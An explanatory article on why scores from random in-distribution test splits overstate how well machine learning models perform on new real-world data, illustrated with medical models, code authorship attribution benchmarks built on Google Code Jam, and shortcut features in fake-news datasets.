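# Why in-distribution test splits overstate how well learned models transfer to unseen real-world data

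## What does a score on a held-out test split measure?

In machine learning, developers build a computer program, called a model, by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, and a medical model learns from scans with a known diagnosis. To test the model, developers keep some examples out of training and count how often it gets them right. They usually pick these examples at random from the same dataset as the training examples, which makes them an in-distribution test split. A model often scores higher on such a split than on deployment data, which is the data it processes once people use it, such as scans from another hospital, messages from another year, or code from another website.

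Some of the better evidence of this problem comes from medicine. Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, reviewed 264 studies of models that diagnose the disease. The median accuracy was 95.3% among the 252 that reported one, but only 20 of the 264 had tested their model on a different cohort, site or dataset. Ten studies allowed a direct comparison of internal and external performance, and external performance was lower in eight. In radiology, the review *Radiology artificial intelligence* found 77 studies with both internal and external scores. On external data, performance dropped by 6% on average, and 60 of the 77 lost 10% or less, but the changes ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% reduction. Performance usually drops, then, but the average doesn't reliably predict how much a single model will lose.

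### Training, validation and test data

Developers commonly divide a dataset into three parts. They use the training data to set the model's parameters, the internal numbers that turn an input into an answer. The validation data help them choose between versions of the model, for example ones that differ in size or training time. Once every choice is final, they run the model on the test data to get the score they report in the paper. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Its users often set aside some of the 60,000 for validation.

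*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the norm of scoring models on unseen data partly to DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA had funded artificial intelligence research that promised a great deal, but it had no good way to check progress. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, which gave competitors a concrete problem and public training data, then evaluated them on data they had not seen.

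Suppose a finished model would correctly answer a share p of all the items that some process could produce. If each test item is a random draw from that process, the model answers it correctly with probability p, so its expected average over n items is also p. This makes the test score an unbiased estimate of p. The score on a single test set may be too high or too low, but the errors average out over many test sets.

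Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for reading a test score this way. The test data must be independent of the model, the items must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. If developers try many versions of a model on one test set and report the best, the test data are no longer independent of the model. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the reported version's test error will then understate its true error.

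If a dataset consists of essays from one university, "the same process" means essays by those students, on those assignments, in those years. A model's score on a random test split is an unbiased estimate of its performance on more essays of that kind, but not necessarily on essays in general.

### How far chance can move the score

For a model with true accuracy p and a test set of n independent items, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured and the true accuracy, is

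sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.95 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0069, or about 0.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a measured accuracy of 95% is compatible with a true accuracy between roughly 93.6% and 96.4%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) works out the worst case, a model that is right half the time. Testing such a model takes 2,500 items to reduce one standard error to one percentage point, and 10,000 to reduce two standard errors to one point. A guarantee that does not rely on large-sample approximations needs about 15,000 items.

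Some popular tests are far smaller. HumanEval has 164 Python programming problems. If a model solves 85% of them, its score has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 5.5 points on each side.

The formula also assumes that items are independent, and often they are not. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, so the test provides less information than 9,622 independent questions would. The naive standard error was 0.44 points, but a formula that accounts for the grouping gave 1.34, about three times as much. On RACE-H, another reading test, the same correction changed the standard error by only about 10%.

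Sampling error is the best understood reason two scores differ, and usually the smallest. With 10,000 test items, chance cannot plausibly explain a ten-point drop on new data. A larger test split would not have revealed the problem either, because more items from the same dataset only help estimate the model's score on that kind of data more precisely.

### Accuracy, top-1 accuracy and AUC

The apparent size of a drop in performance also depends on the measure. Accuracy is the share of items that a model labels correctly. When there are many possible labels, top-1 accuracy counts an item as correct only if the model's highest-ranked label is right, while top-5 accuracy accepts the right label anywhere in the first five. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted by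 object. The best model they tested fell 11 points in top-1 accuracy, from 83% to 72%, but only 6 points in top-5 accuracy, from 96% to 90%.

A detector, which separates positive cases from negative ones, typically gives each item a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of positives that the detector labels yes, and specificity is the share of negatives that it labels no. AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

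AUC can stay high while a model's decisions get much worse. *Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model* describes a neural network that looks for lesions in images from a swallowed camera capsule. Between the internal test and an external one, AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.922, but accuracy fell from 97.9% to 85.5% and specificity from 98.7% to 76.0%. The network wrongly flagged about one in 77 healthy images in the internal test and nearly one in four in the external test.

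### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the process that generates the training data and the process that generates later data. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) changes, where x is an input and y is its correct label. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives everyday examples.

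- **Covariate shift:** the inputs p(x) change while the right label for a given input stays the same, as when a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to sort cartoons of them.
- **Label shift:** the frequencies p(y) of the labels change while the examples within each label look as they did before, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not alter.
- **Concept shift:** the right label for a given input, p(y | x), changes, as with the American names for soft drinks, which differ from region to region.

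A related case is subpopulation shift, in which the same groups are present but in new proportions.

Real data rarely change in just one of these ways, and in the capsule study two changes partly masked each other. The published rates imply that about half of the internal test images showed lesions, compared with about 69% of the external ones. The network was better at detecting lesions than at recognizing healthy images, so the larger share of lesions raised its external accuracy. If half of the external images had shown lesions, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given an accuracy of 82.8% instead of 85.5%. If only one in ten had, accuracy would have been about 77%.

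No method can handle every shift without some assumption about how the data can change. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Unlabelled pictures from the new situation would look normal, so only correct labels for some of them would reveal the failure.

### Three differences between the reported score and the deployment score

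Four scores are enough to sort the causes of overstatement. Take a model that developers trained on data from one source, meaning a single contest, website, hospital, repository or dataset. "Author" here stands for whoever or whatever lies behind a group of related items: a programmer, a patient, a speaker, a software project. Let

- R be the score that the developers report,
- K the model's true score on new items from the authors it already knows,
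- N its true score on items from new authors within the same source, and
- D its true score on deployment data.

Then

R − D = (R − K) + (K − N) + (N − D).

The equation always holds because K and N cancel. R − K is the *estimation difference*. It comes from sampling error and from data snooping, which is letting information unavailable in deployment, such as test data or future data, influence how developers build or choose a model. K − N is the *author difference*, the advantage of having trained on other work by the same people. N − D is the *source difference*, which covers every other change between the original source and the place of use.

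The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Score | Percent | Fall from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| R: reported on the test split | 95 | |
| K: new items, known authors, same source | 94 | 1 (estimation difference) |
| N: new authors, same source | 84 | 10 (author difference) |
| D: deployment source | 70 | 14 (source difference) |

The reported score overstates performance in deployment by 25 points. A test split ten times as large could remove about one point of that error. Keeping every author out of either the training or the test split would expose another ten points, and the remaining 14 can be detected only with data from a different source.

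Any of the three can be zero or negative. An unlucky draw of hard test items puts R below K. If authors leave no recognisable mark on their items, K equals N. If deployment data is easier than the benchmark, with cleaner images or more clear-cut cases, D is higher than N. The improvements among the radiology studies could have come from easier external data or from chance in a small test.

Recht and colleagues used a similar decomposition for ImageNet. They split the change between the old and new test scores into an adaptivity gap (the effect of tuning models to the old test set), a distribution gap (the effect of differences between the two collection processes), and a generalization gap (the sampling error of the new test). Their version has no term for authors, but it includes one for chance in the second measurement, which matters because nobody observes D directly either. They also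 point out that a single model's scores can't show how much of a drop comes from adaptivity and how much from distribution, so they had to compare many models to form a view.

The identity holds by arithmetic, but the sizes of its parts depend partly on which change comes first. If someone changed the source first, by collecting the known authors' work from the new website, and then brought in new authors, the total would still be 25 points, but the author and source differences might not be the same. If a style that identifies a programmer in contest entries disappears in office code, the author difference will be large within the contest and small outside it. Measuring N also requires care. The direct way is to run the existing model on items collected from new authors. Researchers more often split the old dataset again by author and retrain, which produces a model trained on fewer people's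 work than the original.

The source difference also combines the effect of unfamiliar data with that of harder data. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, gives the example of a model that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder for any model to tell apart, even one trained on photographs from that region. To remove the effect of difficulty, *WILDS* kept the test photographs fixed and changed the training data. A model trained partly on data from the test countries reached 63.3% accuracy, while one trained without any reached 49.6%, so unfamiliarity accounted for 13.7 points.

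On another of the ten tasks, finding tumours in tissue images, the ordinary comparison gave 93.2% on held-out images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on images from a new hospital. Part of that gap may come from a difference in difficulty between the two sets of images. These figures don't show how common large gaps are, because the *WILDS* team picked datasets for their large drops and left out others where performance held up. When a developer is deciding whether to deploy, it matters less whether the new data is hard or unfamiliar, since users experience D whatever its cause. The distinction becomes important later, when the developer has to choose between collecting local training data and giving up on the task.

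The transfer gap, a simpler quantity, is the score on the in-distribution test split minus the score on data from a new source. If the new source is the deployment source and its authors are also new, the transfer gap equals R − D, apart from sampling error in the score on the new data.

### Two meanings of transfer

Studies use "transfer" to mean either applying a trained model to a new source without changing its parameters, or training the same method (the architecture, features and training recipe) from scratch on data from the new source. The identity above is about the first meaning. A paper that reports 95% on each of five datasets, after training separately on each, has shown that the method works on all five. But all five scores are in-distribution, so they don't measure a transfer gap.

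Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared four ways of detecting COVID-19 from the health records of emergency patients at four English hospital trusts: Oxford University Hospitals (OUH), PUH, UHB and BH. They applied models from other trusts unchanged, applied them with a new threshold set on local data, fine-tuned them (continued their training) on local data, and trained models locally from the start. During development, they set every model to reach a sensitivity of 0.85.

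| Trust | AUC, imported model unchanged | AUC, fine-tuned locally | AUC, trained locally | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OUH | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.757 | 0.804 |
| PUH | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.792 |
| UHB | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.710 | 0.883 |
| BH | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 0.862 | 0.862 |

The figures for imported and fine-tuned models are averages. Importing a model lowers AUC by at most 0.033, but it can lower sensitivity substantially. At PUH, the imported models caught 67% of infected patients instead of the intended 85%. They still ranked patients nearly as well as a local model did, but the old threshold was wrong for PUH, and moving it recovered much of the loss without retraining.

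At BH, the imported models even had a higher average AUC than the model trained on site. BH had 1,177 patients in total, while each of the other trusts had more than 10,000, so the local model had little training data. The confidence interval for its AUC runs from 0.826 to 0.978, so the ranking could be due to chance. Still, the advice to retrain locally is weaker where local data are scarce.

### When a random split is the right test

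A random split is appropriate when deployment data come from the same process and the same authors as the dataset. The author and source differences are then zero, so if the test set is used only once, the score differs from performance in deployment only by sampling error. A phone keyboard that learns from its owner's typing and keeps serving that owner comes close to this case, as does a shop's model of what its existing customers will buy next. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers on how to evaluate language technology, likewise concludes that the purpose of an evaluation should decide the split and that no single choice is right for every purpose.

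Statisticians have stated the condition exactly for cross-validation, which repeats the random split so that every item serves once as test data. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) proves that the estimate is unbiased whenever the held-out items have the same statistical relation to the training data as the future items will. The paper calls it a misperception that related items always bias the estimate. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extend the proof from squared error to any loss function.

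In their basic model, each outcome is the sum of a part that depends on the input, a fixed offset for each person, and random noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the offsets have a variance of 4 across people and the noise has a variance of 1. A model that has perfectly learnt the input part and every known person's offset will have an average squared error of 1 on new items from those people. For a new person, it can do no better than assume the average offset, so its error rises to 5. Random cross-validation would give an error of 1, which is correct for a service with a fixed set of users but understates the error on new customers by a factor of five.

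The assumption that held-out and future data come from the same process can also fail for people already in the training data. Yuval and Rosset consider data with a second offset, one for each day of measurement. A random split puts items from the same person and the same day in both the training and test sets. Future items from that person will come from a new day, so they share less with the training data than the held-out items did. The random split is therefore too optimistic, though less so than for new people. This matters for most deployed models because they are used on later days than those in their training data.

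Code authorship attribution requires the same authors in both the training and test sets, because a program can only name people whose code it has seen. As long as it is used only on code by those people, the author difference is zero by construction. Its reported score can still differ from its deployment score because of the estimation difference and, above all, the source of the code.

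## What happens when a benchmark comes from one programming contest?

A code authorship attribution model tries to identify which of a set of known programmers wrote a new piece of code. Teachers could use such a model to look for ghostwritten homework, investigators to trace malware, and employers to unmask staff who contribute anonymously to open-source software. Researchers have tested most of these models on data from one source, Google Code Jam, a yearly competition in which contestants wrote short programs under a time limit.

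### Why Google Code Jam became the standard

Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, imagine a project in which Bob writes the user interface and Alice writes the network code. A model trained on their files could tell them apart by topic alone, without learning anything about their style. In the Code Jam programming contest, everyone in a round gets the same problems, so topic can't identify the author. The contest also offered solutions by thousands of people from 166 countries, each under the contestant's own account.

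The team collected nine C++ solutions from each of 1,600 contestants, typically about 70 lines long. They converted each file into numbers describing its layout (tabs or spaces, blank lines), its vocabulary and its grammar, which they represented with an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program nest inside each other. In each round of testing, they trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, on eight solutions per person and tested it on the ninth. It identified the right contestant about 93% of the time (the abstract gives 94%), while a random guess would be right once in 1,600 tries. The largest earlier experiment had involved 46 programmers and reached 67%.

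The 1,600 contestants competed in different years, so they did not all solve the same problems. The headline accuracy therefore lacks part of the control that made the contest attractive, but smaller experiments suggest that this matters only a little. With 250 contestants who all solved the same nine problems, accuracy was 95.1% on solutions from 2014 and 96.8% on solutions from 2012. With 250 contestants and a mixture of problems from all years, it was 98.0%.

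Caliskan-Islam and colleagues acknowledged that they had not studied forensic or legal uses directly, and that they could not use contest files to measure the effect of a company's style rules or of several people editing the same code. Later work mostly used the same source. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan, 2015) used contest files to identify programmers from compiled programs, with 96% accuracy for 100 candidates and 83% for 600. *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms* (Yemets and Horváth, 2026) cites a neural network that reached 92% to 97% with as many as 8,903 contestants.

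### Templates that contestants paste into every file

Giving everyone the same problems removed one clue but left others. Some are trivial. Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2024) point out in *OCEAN* that many contest files contain automatically generated comments with an author tag. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) found a less obvious clue in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* by comparing each contestant's files with one another. They had 1,632 C++ files from the 2017 contest, written by 204 people who had all solved the same eight problems. Most of these people pasted a personal template into file after file. Contestants prepare such code in advance to save time, and the finished solution often doesn't use it.

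A block of text that one person repeats in every file is almost a signature. It is also a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the benchmark but not in the task more generally, because programmers at work have little reason to paste the same unused functions into every file.

Arp and colleagues wrote a tool that deletes unused code and tried it on two leading attribution methods, including the random forest of 2015. When they cleaned only the test files, without retraining the models, accuracy fell by 48% for both methods. When they also cleaned the training files and retrained, accuracy was only 6% below the original level for one method and 7% for the other.

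*I Can Find You in Seconds!* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the starting accuracy. It tested the same two methods on 1,632 C++ files by 204 contestants from 2017 and measured accuracies of 85% and 90.5%. A fall of 48% from those levels leaves an accuracy between 37% and 47%, depending on the method and on whether the 48% is in percentage points or relative to the starting accuracy. Guessing among 204 people would be right 0.5% of the time, so even the misled models did far better than chance.

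The large drop shows how heavily the original models relied on the templates, which were an easier signal than the rest of the code. Part of the drop may be a side effect of the cleaning, since the random forest divides many of its counts by file length, and deleting code changes all of them. The small drop after retraining is more encouraging, because it shows that the code contestants actually used was nearly enough to tell 204 people apart. But the retrained models were still tested on contest files from the same contestants under the same conditions, so their score is as in-distribution as the original one.

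### Splitting one codebase by folder

Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2021), in *Authorship Attribution of Source Code*, studied the question in professional software. They built a random forest and a neural network, both using short paths through the syntax tree, and first tested them on a public set of 40 Java projects, each with a single author. With a random split of the files, both models reached about 98% accuracy.

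In that dataset, each author corresponds to one project. The test files come from the same 40 projects as the training files, so a model can do well by recognising a project's subject, libraries and naming. The team therefore used IntelliJ IDEA, a large programming tool whose public code had around 500 contributors between 2004 and 2020. They kept only newly created methods (named blocks of code that each do one job), because each has one clear author. In the hardest version of this test, the neural network picked the correct author from 21 developers 22% of the time, compared with just under 5% for guessing.

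The paper's fall from 98% to 22% compares two very different tests. One used whole files and the other used single methods, which contain less information. The IntelliJ developers shared naming rules and internal libraries, while the 40 authors did not. The tests also split their data differently, and the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the fall.

A second experiment isolates the effect of the split. Java programmers keep their code in nested folders, and files in the same folder usually belong to the same part of the program. The researchers used the depth of the deepest folder containing two files to measure how closely the files were related. They chose a depth and divided each developer's methods so that all methods inside the same folder at that depth went to the same side of the split.

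At depth 1, whole branches of the project go into either the training data or the test data. A developer's training examples might come only from the core platform, and their test examples only from plugins. At depth 9, only code from the same deeply nested folder has to stay together, so the model can train on code from a neighboring folder. The researchers left out developers whose work they could not divide in suitable proportions at every depth. All nine versions therefore contain the same people and the same methods, and the training sets differ in size by less than 3%.

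The neural network scored 48% at depth 9 and 22% at depth 1. The random forest scored 42.2% and 19.6%. Only the division of methods between the training and test sets changed, and that cut both models' accuracy by more than half. The neural network would probably have scored higher than 48% on a purely random split, since methods from the same file would also have appeared in both sets.

The split at depth 1 is harsh in one respect. The team divided each developer's folders separately, so a folder that supplies one developer's test code may also supply a colleague's training code. A model that has learned to associate the folder with the colleague will then confidently give the wrong name. This is a fair test for developers who move to another team's part of the program, but it is harder than testing on code from a new project, where the model has not learned to associate the folders with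 anyone.

The folder experiment accounts for 26 of the 76 points between 98% and 22%. The other 50 come from some mixture of shorter samples, shared conventions and different people, and no experiment in the paper separates their effects.

Time also affected accuracy. The researchers sorted each developer's methods by date, split them into ten equal parts, trained on one part and tested on the later ones. Over the longest gaps, accuracy could fall to less than a third of its level on neighbouring parts, though some of that may reflect changes in the project rather than the developer. Two other Java projects, Gradle and Mule, showed the same patterns for folders and time. In the contest data, by contrast, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues saw no major loss when they trained on solutions from 2012 and tested on a problem from 2014, perhaps because contestants do much the same kind of work every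 year.

### Many fragments from one account

A developer is not anonymous just because accuracy for a single method is 22%. Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017), in *Git Blame Who?*, quote a sceptic who would believe in the technique once it worked on large GitHub histories instead of Code Jam. They collected C++ code from GitHub, a website where programmers share and jointly edit software, and used a tool that identifies the last person to change each line. They obtained at least 150 fragments from each of 106 programmers. In a subset they examined closely, more than half of the fragments were one line long.

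A random forest attributed about 70% of single fragments correctly. Averaging its predictions over fragments from the same account raised accuracy above 95% with two fragments and to 99% with at least 15. A weak classifier that was right on only 38% of single fragments exceeded 90% with ten or more.

This is good evidence that collaborative code can identify people, and it should worry anyone who relies on a pseudonym. But ordinary cross-validation can put neighbouring fragments of one file on both sides of the split, which gives the model an advantage that the folder experiment removes. Pooling fragments also helps only when the errors are scattered. If a developer's new fragments all come from a part of the program that the model associates with a colleague, averaging them will make the wrong answer more certain.

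### From contestants to students

Homework is one of the uses most often proposed for these models, and Yemets and Horváth tested it. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, a neural network pre-trained on program code and English text, on Code Jam and on student work from a technical university. They tested each author on tasks that were not in that author's training data. The student work forms two datasets, one of four exercises with a fixed specification and one of freer projects.

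| Dataset | Candidates | Solutions per author | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Jam, most active contestants | 1,000 | many | 70.7% | 0.10% |
| Code Jam 2022 | 636 | 10 | 27.9% | 0.16% |
| Code Jam 2018 | 1,000 | 10 | 11.3% | 0.10% |
| Coursework, fixed exercises | 690 | 3.4 on average | 0.2% | 0.14% |
| Coursework, open projects | 812 | 3.1 on average | 0.06% | 0.12% |

The top and bottom rows alone don't show that a model able to pick one contestant out of a thousand is useless on students. That conclusion needs several corrections.

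A model trained to identify contestants cannot identify students, so Yemets and Horváth retrained CodeBERT for each dataset. The coursework scores are therefore also in-distribution, and the method, rather than a single trained model, failed to carry over.

The amount of code per person also changes down the table. The 1,000 contestants in the top row are the most active in the collection. Contestants with ten solutions each were much harder to identify, and the students had handed in only three or four pieces of work, some of which were needed as test items. The number of solutions must explain some of the difference between the two Code Jam collections, but it may not explain all of it, because they came from different archives.

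CodeBERT may also be a poor choice for so little data. The 2015 random forest reached 93% with nine solutions per person and 1,600 candidates, while CodeBERT reached 11% to 28% with ten solutions per person and fewer candidates. CodeBERT also reads only the first 512 tokens of a file (the short pieces a language model splits its input into) and ignores the rest. Student code may therefore still contain traces of its author even if this model scores near zero.

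Other results in the same paper suggest that code written outside contests does contain some information about its author. A smaller neural network that reads code character by character identified 17.6% of authors in a group of 100 students and 7.7% in a group of 500, compared with 94.8% and 89.2% for contestants. In a Python course with 500 students, the best model reached 37%, or 185 times the rate of guessing. In a Java course with 97 students, accuracy was 1.7%, barely above chance. The score of 0.06% on the open projects is below chance, but the difference is too small to mean anything by itself. Even if all 2,487 submissions had been test items, that score would amount to one or two correct answers, and guessing would have produced about three.

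The gap remains when the number of files per person is roughly equal. With five solutions per contestant, the best model identified 53.5% of 210 people, and with thirteen it identified 93.7%. With five files per student, the best result was 4.3%, and with fifteen it was 7.8%. Adding files raised accuracy much less for students than for contestants, so a shortage of files cannot be the main reason for the gap.

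Yemets and Horváth suggest several other causes. Beginners write short programs and have few settled habits. They start from the same instructions and examples, and sometimes from the same skeleton code. The labels are also unreliable, because a submission record shows who handed in the work, who may not be the person who wrote it. If students copy from each other, a model may be marked wrong for naming the true author. The study can't separate these causes, and all of its coursework comes from one university. It does show that a school can't rely on a Code Jam score to predict how accurate a model will be on its own students' code, especially when a false match could lead to an accusation of cheating.

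### Running an unchanged model on real projects

A model can be tested on programmers it has never seen if it judges whether two pieces of code have the same author, instead of naming the author of one. Mächtle and colleagues built such a system, so they could run the missing test without changing the trained model. Their models turn each function into a list of numbers and are trained to give similar lists to functions by the same author. Two functions count as a match if their lists are similar enough.

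They trained three models on Code Jam and tested each on two sets of data. One contained code by contestants kept entirely out of training (an author-disjoint split). The other contained functions from seven well-known open-source projects, including Bitcoin, PHP and the web server Nginx. They then did the same with models trained on 464 open-source libraries instead of contest code. The figures are AUCs.

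| Model | Trained on Code Jam: new contestants | Trained on Code Jam: seven projects | Trained on libraries: new authors | Trained on libraries: seven projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character frequencies | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Short character sequences | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| UniXcoder, pre-trained on code | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

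Because the authors are new in every column, the drop from contest to projects is purely a source difference, in the terms of the decomposition above. The drop averages 0.13. For UniXcoder, the best of the three, it is 0.07, which means the model gets 12% of comparisons the wrong way round instead of 5%.

Performance dropped far less than it did in the collapse on coursework. A contest-trained model kept much of its ability on professional code, so models do learn something about style from Code Jam that holds elsewhere. They learned less from it than from the libraries, though, even with about twelve times as many functions in the contest data. Library-trained models did better on the seven projects in all three cases, although two of them had scored lower on their own test split than their contest-trained counterparts. Choosing training data by the score on its own test split would, on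 average, have favored the contest.

The last column also shows roughly how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar data and how much from harder data. Training on libraries recovered 0.06 of UniXcoder's 0.07 drop, so the seven projects were only slightly harder for it than the contest. The same training recovered only 0.02 of the 0.11 drop for the model based on character frequencies, which may be too crude to distinguish colleagues who follow the same conventions.

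### A change of winner, and what else changed

Bogomolov and colleagues ran the same two kinds of model on contest code and on professional code, and the order of the two flipped.

| Dataset | Samples per author | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Jam, C++, 1,600 authors | 9 | 94.8% | 79.3% |
| Code Jam, Python, 70 authors | 10 | 95.9% | 72.3% |
| 40 single-author Java projects | 11 to 712 | 98.5% | 97.9% |
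| IntelliJ IDEA, split at depth 9 | thousands | 42.2% | 48% |
| IntelliJ IDEA, split at depth 1 | thousands | 19.6% | 22% |

The number of samples per author, rather than the contest, may explain why the random forest beat the neural network on Code Jam but not on real software. That number rises down the table along with the realism of the data, and neural networks generally need more examples than random forests do. On the Java projects, where the median author had 54 files, the two models performed too similarly to rank.

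The experiment on time supports the simpler explanation, that the neural network loses its lead when it has less code from each developer. Each model trained on a tenth of every developer's methods. The network did about as well as the random forests for developers with at least 10,000 methods, but fell behind for those with 2,000 to 10,000. Both groups worked on the same program, so the network could fall behind even when the source of the code stayed the same. A company choosing between the two models should first check how much code it has from each developer.

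The table from Mächtle and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison because the models stayed fixed and only the test data changed. After training on Code Jam, the model that uses short character sequences beat the one that uses character frequencies by 0.08 on new contestants, but trailed it by 0.02 on the seven projects. The typical standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.01, so the loss of the 0.08 lead is too large to be luck, though the 0.02 deficit could be.

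### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Newer models score close to 100% on the old benchmarks. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, fine-tuned seven language models for code and scored them by cross-validation on six datasets. The best, DeepSeek-Coder, reached 98% to 100% on three Code Jam sets with 20 to 74 authors, and 96% and 100% on two sets from GitHub.

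The sixth dataset, which was new, holds 4,753 solutions by 198 people to puzzles on LeetCode, a website for practising programming. DeepSeek-Coder got 74% of these right, and the neural network from Bogomolov's team got 32%. Many people solve the same problems on LeetCode, which is also what made Code Jam popular, so identical tasks alone are not enough to produce scores near 100%. The LeetCode solutions are shorter, and DeepSeek-Coder did worse on short snippets, getting 50% right for those with up to 50 tokens and 76% for those with 201 to 500. The set also has more candidates, and people looking for the most efficient answer to a small puzzle often write nearly the same program.

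Dipongkor and colleagues report that accuracy, averaged over seven models, was 64% for solutions in C++ and 94% for those in C#, though C++ had about thirty times as many samples. They attribute this to greater variety of style in C#. There is probably a simpler reason too. The dataset has 142 authors who write C++ and only four who write C#, so a model that recognizes C# has only four authors to choose from.

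Choi and colleagues showed general-purpose chatbots two contest solutions, without training them for the task, and asked whether the same person had written both. The best two, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were right on about 89% of 200 pairs. But Code Jam solutions have been public for years, and some may have been in the chatbots' training data. The researchers therefore collected newer C++ code from GitHub, written by 500 authors and dated between May and October 2024, and gave the models one reference file per author.

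Five hundred files were too many for one prompt, so the test was run as a tournament. In each round, the model compared the unknown file with up to twelve candidates and picked the closest, which went on to the next round. Gemini found the right author for 65% of 300 files and GPT-4o for 66%, where guessing would give 0.2%. On the earlier task, which used contest code and ten candidates or fewer, Gemini's best score was 88.5% and GPT-4o's was 71.5%. That task also allowed the answer "none of these", so the change of source may not explain why the gap closed. Stronger models have since replaced both, so higher scores are probably possible.

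The result is remarkable for one example per person, but it may be partly due to how the team chose its data. To be sure of the labels, they took only repositories with a single contributor. The reference file and the unknown file can then come from the same repository, so a model can find the right author by recognising the project, as with the 40 Java projects.

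## Why do models learn the marks of a source instead of the task?

The templates that contestants paste into their files are one example of the marks that every way of collecting data leaves in it. Others include a website's formatting, a hospital's stamp on a scan and the traces of a camera's image compression. A mark does little harm if it appears equally often with every label, but it becomes a shortcut when examples with different labels come from different sources.

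Many researchers train fake-news detectors on a collection of 21,417 real articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the agency's name in brackets in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A detector could therefore sort nearly all of the articles correctly by checking for that one word.

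Models quickly learn to rely on such a word. Training changes a model's parameters in whatever way reduces errors on the training examples, without any information about why a feature goes with a label. A model may even rely on a simple feature when a more complex one is more informative, as neural networks did in research cited by *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a study of compression traces in photographs.

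A random split hides the problem. It puts articles from Reuters and from the flagged websites into the training and test sets in about the same proportions, so the word predicts the label equally well in both. For this reason, *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), which examines fake-news and sarcasm detectors, concludes that a standard 80/20 split cannot detect shortcut learning. Mixing many sources does not solve the problem by itself. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which draws on 13 sources of add-ons for AI agents, points out that a random split can still put each source's conventions in both the training and test sets.

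### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model must choose between two equally common labels using two clues. One is a task feature that points to the right label 80% of the time, in the benchmark and everywhere else. The other is a source mark that points to the right label 98% of the time in the benchmark but 50% of the time outside it. For any given label, the two clues err independently.

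A clue that is right with probability p deserves a weight equal to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The best classifier for the benchmark adds up the weights in favour of each label and picks the label with the larger total. The weights are

task feature: ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39

source mark: ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89.

Whenever the clues disagree, a classifier that minimises errors therefore predicts the label that the mark indicates. Among 1,000 benchmark items, the clues disagree on about 212, and the mark indicates the correct label for 196 of those.

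| Classifier | Accuracy in the benchmark | Accuracy outside |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the benchmark (follows the mark) | 98% | 50% |
| Task feature alone | 80% | 80% |

A developer who compares the two on a random test split will choose the first, which is no better than chance outside the benchmark. A larger test set would only measure the 98% more precisely. The classifier's confidence doesn't reveal the problem either. Outside the benchmark, when the clues agree, it assigns a probability of 99.5% to its answer but is right 80% of the time. When they disagree, it assigns 92% and is right 20% of the time.

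In about 20 of 1,000 test items, the mark points to the wrong label, and the classifier gets every one of them wrong. These errors are evidence of the problem, but they are hard to notice in the average score. A developer who knew about the mark could pick out those items and examine them separately.

Real data usually offer more than one task feature, which makes the drop in accuracy smaller. With three independent task features that are each right 80% of the time, the best classifier on the benchmark follows the mark unless all three features disagree with it. This classifier scores 98.2% inside the benchmark and 75.2% outside it. A majority vote of the three task features would score 89.6% in both places.

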